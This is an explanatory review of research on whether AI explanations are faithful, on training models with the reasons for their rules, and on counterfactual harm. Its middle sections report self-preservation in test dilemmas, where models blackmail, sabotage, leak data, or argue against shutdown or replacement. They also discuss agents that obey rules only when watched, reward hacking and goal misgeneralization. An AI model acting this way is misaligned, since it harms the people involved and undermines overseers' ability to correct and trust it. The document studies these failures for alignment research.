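This is a single case with textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against trusting medical answers because of it. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other medical cases were less clear. In one, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Its representations of heart failure and acute coronary syndrome both made this question more likely. The heart failure representation drew on his symptoms, as it should, but the acute coronary syndrome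 representation received only weak input from them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy answer

Queloz and Beckmann use findings like these to set four conditions that a model's inner workings would have to meet for its answer to deserve trust. The preeclampsia case illustrates each one.

- **A sound mechanism is present.** The model must contain something that reflects the dependencies that matter to the task, such as the links between the disease and its symptoms.
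- **The case brings it into play.** The mechanism must become active for this patient, even if nobody names the disease.
- **It is applied correctly.** The model must connect the mechanism to the right facts. A model that mistook an earlier pregnancy for a current one could reason well about preeclampsia and still mislead the doctor.
- **It controls the output.** Other mechanisms must not outweigh it. The suppression experiment is evidence of control, because the answer changed when the mechanism was gone.

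The mechanism need not be elegant or unique. Queloz and Beckmann count Claude's way of adding as potentially sound, since a rough estimate and a rule for last digits can together give an exact answer, though neither can alone. They also warn against expecting one mechanism per task. Researchers who searched the small model GPT-2 twenty times for the part responsible for one task found several parts that could each perform it, with little overlap.

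Queloz and Beckmann tie the first condition to the depth of a model's understanding and the other three to how far that understanding controls its behaviour. Any of the four can fail, so a single error does not prove that understanding is absent, as with the taxi model that had a good map.

They apply this to GPT-4o's failed rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such understanding an illusion, but Queloz and Beckmann point out that GPT-4o could explain the scheme and detect the error, so it had some understanding. We can't tell from its behaviour whether a mechanism for producing rhymes was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed. Evidence from another model suggests that such a mechanism can work intermittently. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented candidates for the rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it began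 the line. They caution that their tools may have missed such representations in the other poems.

This view could excuse any failure, because the failure could always be attributed to a sound mechanism that others overrode. The claim that a mechanism is present therefore needs its own evidence, such as an experiment that finds the mechanism and shows that strengthening it corrects the answers. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that an ordinary language model already contained mechanisms for the separate moves a reasoning model makes, such as planning, checking and backtracking. Steering the ordinary model's internal activity so that it made the right move at the right time closed most of the performance gap between the two models.

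Queloz and Beckmann also treat explaining a procedure and carrying it out as different abilities, and hold that someone must check each time whether understanding extends from one to the other. So even on their account, which is generous to language models, a good explanation is evidence about performance only after someone has shown that the two are linked.

### Testing an explanation against behaviour

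An explanation of one case implies what the system should do in others, and people can test these implications without inspecting the model's internals. They predict what the system will do if a factor in the explanation changes, then change that factor and compare the result with their prediction.

Suppose an advisory system recommends intensive care for a woman with pneumonia, explaining that she has asthma and that early, aggressive treatment keeps asthmatics alive. From this explanation, a doctor could write down what the system should recommend if details of the case changed, before testing any of those changes.

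| Change to the invented case | What the explanation implies | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| She does not have asthma | Intensive care becomes less urgent | Something other than asthma drove the advice |
| The hospital has no intensive care unit | Transfer her to one that does | The system had tied asthma to a phrase, not to the treatment |
| She has a different insurer | The advice stays the same | An unnamed factor affects the advice |

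Changing the insurer matters as much as the other changes, because an explanation can mislead by leaving out a factor as well as by naming a false one. The doctor has to draw the implications from the whole explanation. If the woman also had dangerously low oxygen, the system would be right to recommend intensive care with or without asthma. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the doctor should ask each version several times.

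Passing this test shows that the explanation is faithful, but not that the advice is good. A system might recommend sending the woman home because asthmatics in the records die less often, and recommend admission when the doctor removes asthma from the input. Its explanation would correctly predict its behaviour, but its advice could kill her. The doctor therefore also has to compare the system's answers with the right ones. A faithful explanation helps with this too, because she can spot the mistake in the system's reasoning before it harms a patient. Doctors in the 1990s could spot the same mistake because the rule about asthma was readable.

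*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models do on the first comparison. The researchers developed the measure partly because hints seldom mislead the newest models, so the older test has little to detect. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then chose a similar case from the same data, differing in at most two features, and had five other models each predict the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. They used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven datasets.

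The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 points, which gives a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so explanations were informative for every model, but even the best left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Inconsistent answers account for only part of this shortfall. The researchers estimated that one model, Qwen3-32B, could have scored 77.8% given the randomness in its answers, but it scored 35.6%.

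Scores were highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6.0%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors in this way, and the rate was around 7% for the leading models.

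Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and they conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. The predictors therefore seem to have gained mostly from seeing a plausible reason for the answer, which any capable model can supply, and relatively little from insight into the particular model.

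People may benefit as well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well human users and language models could predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive. Neither result shows what happens when a model has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues studied settings where the model had no clear incentive to mislead, and they note that an average score may give too little assurance where a single failure is serious.

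Developers can also train for this kind of faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when a second model could predict, from its written reasoning, how it would answer a changed question. Some experiments removed a cue from the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Training raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of such cues by 35 points. The model learned to acknowledge when a cue had decided its answer, not to ignore the cue. When the changes were more general, such as asking about a different object or reversing the question, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. A good score on the kind of change used in training is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, so anyone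 who tests the model's explanations should include changes that the developers did not train on.

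## Training a model on the reasons for its rules

Besides testing a model's explanations, developers can try to teach it the right reasons during training. They can't show it every situation it will meet, so they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and hope that it also behaves well in cases the examples leave out. Several research groups have included the reasons for the desired behaviour in this training to see whether models then do better in unfamiliar cases.

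### What examples leave open

Suppose a hospital's advisory system learns from examples in which it refuses to discharge pneumonia patients with asthma until a doctor has signed a form. The examples fit the rule "asthmatics need a signature" and the rule "a doctor must check that anyone who could get worse at home will have care there" equally well. The rules give different answers for a patient with chronic lung disease, or when a clerk has stamped the form without asking the doctor. More examples of asthmatics with signed forms would not help the system choose between the rules, but a sentence explaining what the signature is for would.

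Probability theory gives a simple picture of this. After seeing some examples, a learner's relative confidence in rules A and B is

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)]

If both rules predict every example, the last factor is 1, and the learner keeps the preference it started with. In this account, teaching a reason changes that starting preference. A few examples that fit only the other rule can still override it by shifting the last factor. Neural networks do not literally do this calculation, but it predicts many of the experimental results.

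### Agents that had to predict an explanation

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues tested the idea in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2022), using agents that learned from rewards in simulated rooms. Each room held four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In the ambiguous version of the training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any one of them. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

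Agents trained only on rewards mostly chose by colour, the simplest cue. Other agents also had to produce a sentence during training explaining why a choice was right or wrong, and each agent's explanations always mentioned the same single feature. In the test, where they received no explanations, these agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it.

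Sentences picked at random from any possible room gave no benefit, and sentences that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done helped much less than relevant ones. Giving agents the explanations to read, instead of training them to produce the explanations, did not help either.

In a harder task, only one feature counted in each round, and the agent had to find out which. It had three trials in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture, followed by a fourth trial with a larger reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments.

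The explanations came from a program that knew the right answer, and they helped partly by pointing to the feature that mattered. The agents started with no knowledge of language, so they had to learn what the explanations meant through many repetitions. Lampinen and colleagues note that people cannot supply explanations in fields they do not understand well, such as protein structure, and that forcing a system to follow simple explanations could do harm in such fields.

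### Refusals, reasons and advice

Language models already know a great deal about reasons, so developers can teach them with ordinary text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model works on its own as an agent and can protect itself or reach its goal by doing something unethical. Claude Sonnet 4 made the unsafe choice in 22% of runs, averaged across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

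The researchers generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these reduced unsafe choices only to 15%. They then generated new answers after instructing the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model also refused the unethical option, but it discussed ethics and values more. In one, a model facing an unfair comparison of its performance declined to falsify the data, explained why, and proposed to object through proper channels. Fine-tuning on the best set of such answers reduced unsafe choices to about 3%.

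The most efficient training data was quite different from the test. In these conversations, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of reasoned refusals.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
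| Refusals in dilemmas like the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on this assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. Training on near-copies therefore also deprives the developer of a test that could have revealed a wider problem.

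These results fit the hypothesis, but the training sets being compared differed in more than whether they gave reasons. To produce the advice, a model drafted an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. It then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of unsafe choices after training was 19%, barely lower than with no training. The first drafts were already thoughtful advice from a capable model, so including some reasoning was probably not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both. These are also the reasons the model gives the user, which may not be the ones that determine its choices.

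In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well and the narration describes their reasons. The documents and stories did not mention the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know whether the stories' focus on careful reasoning and psychological health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

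Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the broader assessment. The models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they could not have read about them. But Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and that they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

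### The same examples after different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaner test of whether reasons determine what a model learns from examples. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, added a stage called midtraining between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns from a large number of generated documents that discuss its model specification, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution.

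Researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and gave each a different specification. Both specifications listed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second came to support more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given a specification but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so reasons and examples worked best together.

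The researchers then applied the method to dilemmas like Anthropic's. The model worked as a company's email agent, learned that the company might replace it, and could leak confidential information or put an employee in danger to prevent this. Its specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The test differed from the fine-tuning examples, which were simple conversations with a single question and answer. The two models below come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

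| Unsafe actions in the email tests | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of midtraining shrank as fine-tuning increased. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero unsafe actions with or without the documents. Li and colleagues therefore warn that midtraining may add little for models that get a lot of reasoning training, though by then the test was too easy to show a difference. The reasons may still have mattered, because the examples themselves contained reasoning. Without that reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many examples to match the midtrained version. A developer may therefore be able to teach reasons through either documents or many worked examples.

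### Explained rules or more rules

A developer that can write only a limited amount of text can use it to explain its rules or to add more. Clear rules are predictable, and outsiders can check whether a model has followed them, but no one can foresee every case. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution on this trade-off, including its claim that judgement can adapt to novel situations. Li and colleagues see a disagreement over it between Anthropic's constitution, which leans more on values, and OpenAI's specification, which leans more on rules.

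An earlier Anthropic study compared general and detailed principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained only on the principle that it should do what is good for humanity behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave developers better control over the behaviours they covered.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third split each rule into many subrules. The versions with explanations and subrules were equally long, so length could not account for a difference between them. All the models then received the same amount of training. Both longer versions led to fewer unsafe actions than the rules alone.

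The models differed most clearly in how often they misused their own rules to justify something harmful. For example, a model with a rule to protect the company's interests might argue that the rule requires it to stop the company from replacing it.

| Share of cases in which the model misused its rules | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
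| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked better than subrules here, even though a model that knows a rule's purpose can argue that the purpose doesn't apply in a particular case. Perhaps this is because the explanations also covered why a model should distrust such arguments. But the advantage was 10 points in one model and only 2 in the other, and the comparison covers five rules and one kind of dilemma. It supports explaining rules, but it doesn't show that explanations can replace detailed rules. Where a rule has a definite right answer in every case, such as which drug doses need a second signature, a list may be safer and easier to check.

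### Does the reason do the work?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried a small version of Anthropic's idea with a harmless habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems in which the final answer always appeared in a box, and then asked it other kinds of question, such as what gift to buy. After examples alone, it boxed its answers to 10.3% of these questions. When each training answer also began with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure was 94.5%.

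An irrelevant sentence also worked surprisingly well. When every training answer began with the remark that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model boxed 62.5% of its answers to the other questions. Across different filler sentences, the figure ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. The model may have learned to write the sentence before any answer and then continue as it had after that sentence in training. Much of the gain did not depend on what the sentence said.

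This result weakens the case for training on reasons less than it may seem, because the original sentence stated a policy without saying why anyone would want boxed answers. Lampinen and colleagues used explanations that did point to what mattered, and found that irrelevant explanations gave no benefit. The safer conclusion is that researchers who add reasons to their training data should also try adding irrelevant text of the same length as a control. Neither of the two Anthropic reports describes such a control.

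The researchers also trained a slightly newer small model to give weight to animal suffering, and trained other copies to argue against being shut down. In both cases, the habit was stronger in new situations when the training answers included the relevant reasons than when they made the same recommendation for ordinary practical reasons. In the shutdown case, the trained model played a university help desk during a system migration. A user repeatedly asked only for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running. Reasons can therefore strengthen a bad habit as well as a good one, so the method's value depends on the reasons a developer chooses.

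The researchers also checked whether later training would undo the effect. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues, one fine-tuned on examples alone and one first trained on the documents, and trained both further on harmless questions unrelated to the dilemmas. At the worst point, the version trained without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the other. This was a single run, so the exact figures could easily change, but it suggests that documents about the reasons make good behaviour last longer, though not permanently. The fine-tuning had also lowered the model's score on a hard science test. Mixing in ordinary questions that the model had answered itself prevented most of this loss while keeping the good behaviour.

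### Conflicting examples and rules without demonstrations

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by a group outside the big developers, gives more reason for doubt. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk could follow a charter, which sets out who qualifies and who has priority, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on 190 million tokens of documents about either a clerk that follows the charter or one that chooses the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

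The result agreed with the cheese experiment. When the two principles later led to different choices, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the other principle, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

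The formula for comparing rules makes this result less surprising. In the altered set, choosing the cheapest crew explains every assignment, while the charter explains only 98% of them, so a sensible learner would favour profit. It is worrying that so few conflicting examples can cause the change, because a real model's training data come from many sources and will almost certainly include some examples that reward the wrong motive. Asking the model would not have revealed the change, because the versions trained with and without the conflicting examples recited and endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

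In another experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning. The documents described all seven.

| Followed the two clauses that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Without documents about the charter | 19% | 26% |
| With documents about the charter | 53% | 37% |

The gain shrank further when the documents described the two clauses in general terms, without worked examples. In a parallel test with an invented programming language, the models followed the rules they had not seen demonstrated less often as fine-tuning went on. These results weaken the case that a model will act on principles it has only read about. However, the charter's clauses include tie-breaks that depend on a crew's position in a register, which nobody could work out from a purpose such as fairness. The experiment therefore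 tests whether a model obeys rules it has read more than whether it can reason from their purpose.

The kind of later training also matters. In Gemma 4, a Google model, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34% when the researchers fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8% when they rewarded correct assignments and the model did not write out its reasoning. When they rewarded correct assignments and the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

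OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2026. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems choose the right action and avoid the wrong one. It trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems choose badly, and a third on neither kind of document. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. The copies still differed on questions close to the documents, but their average scores were about the same on more realistic tests of acting as an agent. On one test, the copy trained on examples of bad behavior did better than the one trained on examples of good behavior.

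These findings conflict less with Anthropic's than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's documents described fictional scenarios rather than a specification and its reasons, and the company left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. In Anthropic's experiment, the reinforcement learning that followed the documents trained for harmless behaviour, which the reasons also supported. A developer who trains mainly for success at tasks will probably get a result closer to OpenAI's. Baines and colleagues add that their tests used simple settings and mostly a single run each, and that large developers may have better methods than the public ones copied for these tests.

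### Broad improvement without teaching the reasons

Good behaviour can also spread to new cases when developers reward it directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses realistic conversations in which a good answer requires traits such as truthfulness, fairness or caution about serious risks. Each conversation has a list of things a good answer should do. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. The model earns reward for plainly withdrawing the claim and offering only evidence the user can check.

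The conversations made up 5% of the training, and a comparison model received only ordinary training, using the same amount of computation. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and good behaviour, and its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 33 evaluations, with 30 improvements and 3 declines. When Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Another version, whose conversations excluded health and science, did better on 9 of 10 health evaluations.

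The gains reached far beyond the training cases, although nobody taught the model why the traits matter. The training does reward the model for saying certain things on the lists, such as what risk remains, so it may encourage some reasoning. The variety of the conversations may matter too, as Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training carried over better to their dilemmas. As with Anthropic's work, the developer ran the study, though several evaluations came from outside researchers. No one has yet published a direct comparison between rewarding good behaviour across many realistic cases and teaching a model the reasons for it.

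### Whether training can instil a norm

A more basic objection is that a model trained in these ways may never learn to treat a rule as something it must not break. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that rewards can only teach a model to weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. Their example is an email agent that must keep its clients' messages confidential while it negotiates a deal. A person who accepts the rule does not treat closing the deal as a reason to disclose a message, but an agent trained by reward could disclose one if the gain were large enough.

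Training also applies this penalty only when someone notices the violation, so it penalises neither an agent that always keeps confidences nor one that keeps them only when it might get caught. If the only way to finish some task is to break the rule unnoticed, the second agent earns more reward, so training favours it. Baum and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on such training to produce unconditional compliance, and that behavioural tests cannot confirm it, because a test can't show what an agent does when unobserved. They do not claim that every trained model complies only when it might get caught.

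They apply only partly to the methods that Anthropic used. Training on documents or examples doesn't penalise violations, so the model need not learn to treat a rule as a penalty to weigh against the gains from breaking it. One result from Baines and colleagues is consistent with this. After fine-tuning on examples, the model that had read about the charter kept following it even as the charter's choice of crew became more expensive. It became sensitive to cost only once 2% of the examples favoured profit. But the prices covered a limited range in a game with nothing at stake, and most developers go on to train with rewards.

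The objection about unnoticed violations still applies. Documents and examples contain no information about what the model will do when nobody is looking, so they cannot separate an agent that always complies from one that complies only when watched. Supporters of teaching reasons can reply that when both kinds of agent fit the training data equally well, the model's starting preference matters. A model that has learned why confidentiality protects people may be more likely to become the kind that always keeps it. Baum and colleagues accept that starting preferences can affect which agent training produces, but answer that nobody can check the result in the cases that matter. They would therefore make the most important violations impossible, for example by denying the agent the access it would need, rather than rely on its choices.

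A test can still catch an agent of the second kind if the agent believes nobody is watching and breaks the rule. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the agent could not tell it was being tested.

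## Why knowing what would happen does not ensure safe action

An agent may know exactly whom a leak would hurt and still keep confidences only while someone is watching. The argument for trusting systems that understand nevertheless relies on sound judgement about consequences leading to safe action. There is good reason to think that safe action at least requires such judgement, because avoiding harm means not leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is a counterfactual comparison in the strict sense.

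### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients recover.

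| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but recover | 30 | 40 |
| Would have recovered untreated, and recover | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Treatments 1 and 2 have the same recovery rate, so a system that considers only recovery rates cannot distinguish between them. However, treatment 2 saves ten more people who would have died and kills ten who would have recovered on their own. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because it never harms a patient.

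To measure the harm of an action a, one first chooses a default action ā to compare it with, such as giving no treatment. For a patient in circumstances x whose outcome was y, the harm is

Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* she might have had under the default, and U is how good an outcome is for her. The formula counts only the cases in which she would have done better under the default, so good done to one patient does not cancel harm done to another. Benefit counts the cases in which she would have done worse under the default. An action's average advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). To avoid harm, a system can maximise U minus λ times the harm, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. If λ is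 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

General caution does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another example, Alice has invested $80, and her return averages $100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. If the assistant maximises her average return, it multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If it penalises variation, it never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because its score doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

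### Why a fixed score cannot capture harm

Most learning systems maximise a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call such scores factual, because one can calculate them without asking what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, for any factual score, a system that maximises it can choose a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if it is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The theorem assumes that the system has the default and at least two other actions, and that none of these is better for the person than another regardless of the outcome. A system that subtracts harm, with any positive λ, never makes such a choice in any environment, provided that its causal model is right.

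A developer could make the system choose treatment 1 by deducting points for deaths after treatment 2. But suppose the disease changes and the treatments swap roles, so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. Both still have an 80% recovery rate, so the new data look just like the old. The system therefore keeps choosing treatment 1. Among every hundred patients, that treatment now kills ten who would have recovered without it.

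The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not that one is likely. A system that already maximises the patient's average outcome can make a needlessly harmful choice only when two actions tie exactly, since otherwise the other action would have had the better average. A system that penalises harm also needs to know how the same patient would have fared under two treatments, which nobody can observe. Recovery rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are consistent with anywhere between 0 and 20 harmful deaths per 100 patients. To narrow this range, doctors need to know how the treatment works, for example whether the drug or the disease killed the patients who died.

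In practice, near ties probably matter more than exact ones, because a system may accept a great deal of harm for a tiny gain. Richens and colleagues found a near tie between doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They estimated how much each daily dose reduces symptoms, using a model fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg. With the harm penalty λ set to 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose slightly from 19.3 mg could halve the harm with 0.2% less effect, or cut it by 90% with 2% less.

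Harm here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so the figures leave out side effects. They also depend on the model's assumptions about how the same person would respond to different doses. But they suggest that a system that reasoned about harm at all could cause much less of it, with little loss of benefit.

The example also shows how a sensible factual score can fail. In this model, a rule that avoids variable results picks lower doses and so does less harm. But if conditions changed so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation, the same rule would pick a less effective and more harmful dose.

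### Objections to the definition

Critics of the comparative account describe cases it seems to get wrong. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, so by the plain definition Alice hasn't harmed him, though she clearly seems to have. Richens and colleagues reply that the question concerns the direct effect of Alice's action. They work out what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still left him alone, as she actually did. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

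Another objection is that the account implies that Alice harms Bob whenever she doesn't give him golf clubs he would have enjoyed. The reply is that the default has to fit the situation. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is to give him nothing, so she does no harm. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so keeping them harms him.

These replies seem sound, but they require judgements that cannot be derived from a causal model. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking $2. In another, a woman shoots a captive whom she cannot rescue, to spare him death by torture. Intuitively, the thief harms Bob, but philosophers have argued that the woman does not harm the captive. Both cases have the same causal structure, so that structure alone doesn't determine which effects count as harm.

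The choice of default matters just as much in medicine. A doctor who withholds treatment 1 from 100 patients harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but if the default is treatment 1 as standard care, she lets 30 people die who would have lived. A causal model can supply both comparisons, but choosing between them requires someone to decide what doctors owe their patients.

### The same knowledge with another aim

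Whoever sets λ can also make it negative. The system would then use the same causal model to give up some benefit to do more harm. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's theorem that a correct model is enough to find the best policy for any goal defined on its variables.

Suppose the hospital in the invented pneumonia example rewards an advisory system for keeping the death rate inside the intensive care unit low. The system gives the last bed to the patient without asthma, because 4% of such patients die in the unit, compared with 5% of asthmatics, and deaths outside the unit do not count. The system that ranked patients by recorded risk made the same choice because it lacked causal knowledge, and survival falls by the same 14 points in both cases. The new system has a perfect model of the ward, so more causal knowledge would not correct its choice.

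More knowledge can make a system more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two internal models, one of how the world changes and one of what earns reward. Improving the model of the world would normally reduce failures in new situations. But if the model of reward is systematically wrong, the improvement could increase the harm, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

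### A correct reward and a wrong aim

In the bed example, the hospital chose a bad reward, but a system can also learn the wrong aim when its developers reward exactly what they want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random in the test, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

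They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They say abilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward. In these terms, the agent's understanding of the game carried over to the new levels, but its goal did not.

Training could not have separated the two aims, because running to the end and running to the coin earned the same points in every level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves more generally that if two substantially different goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, the trained agent may pursue the wrong one in new conditions.

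More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but the agent went for the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, and a larger share helped further. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, a similarly small share of conflicting examples had the opposite effect and turned the invented clerk away from its charter. Developers can include cases that separate two aims only if they have first thought of the difference between them.

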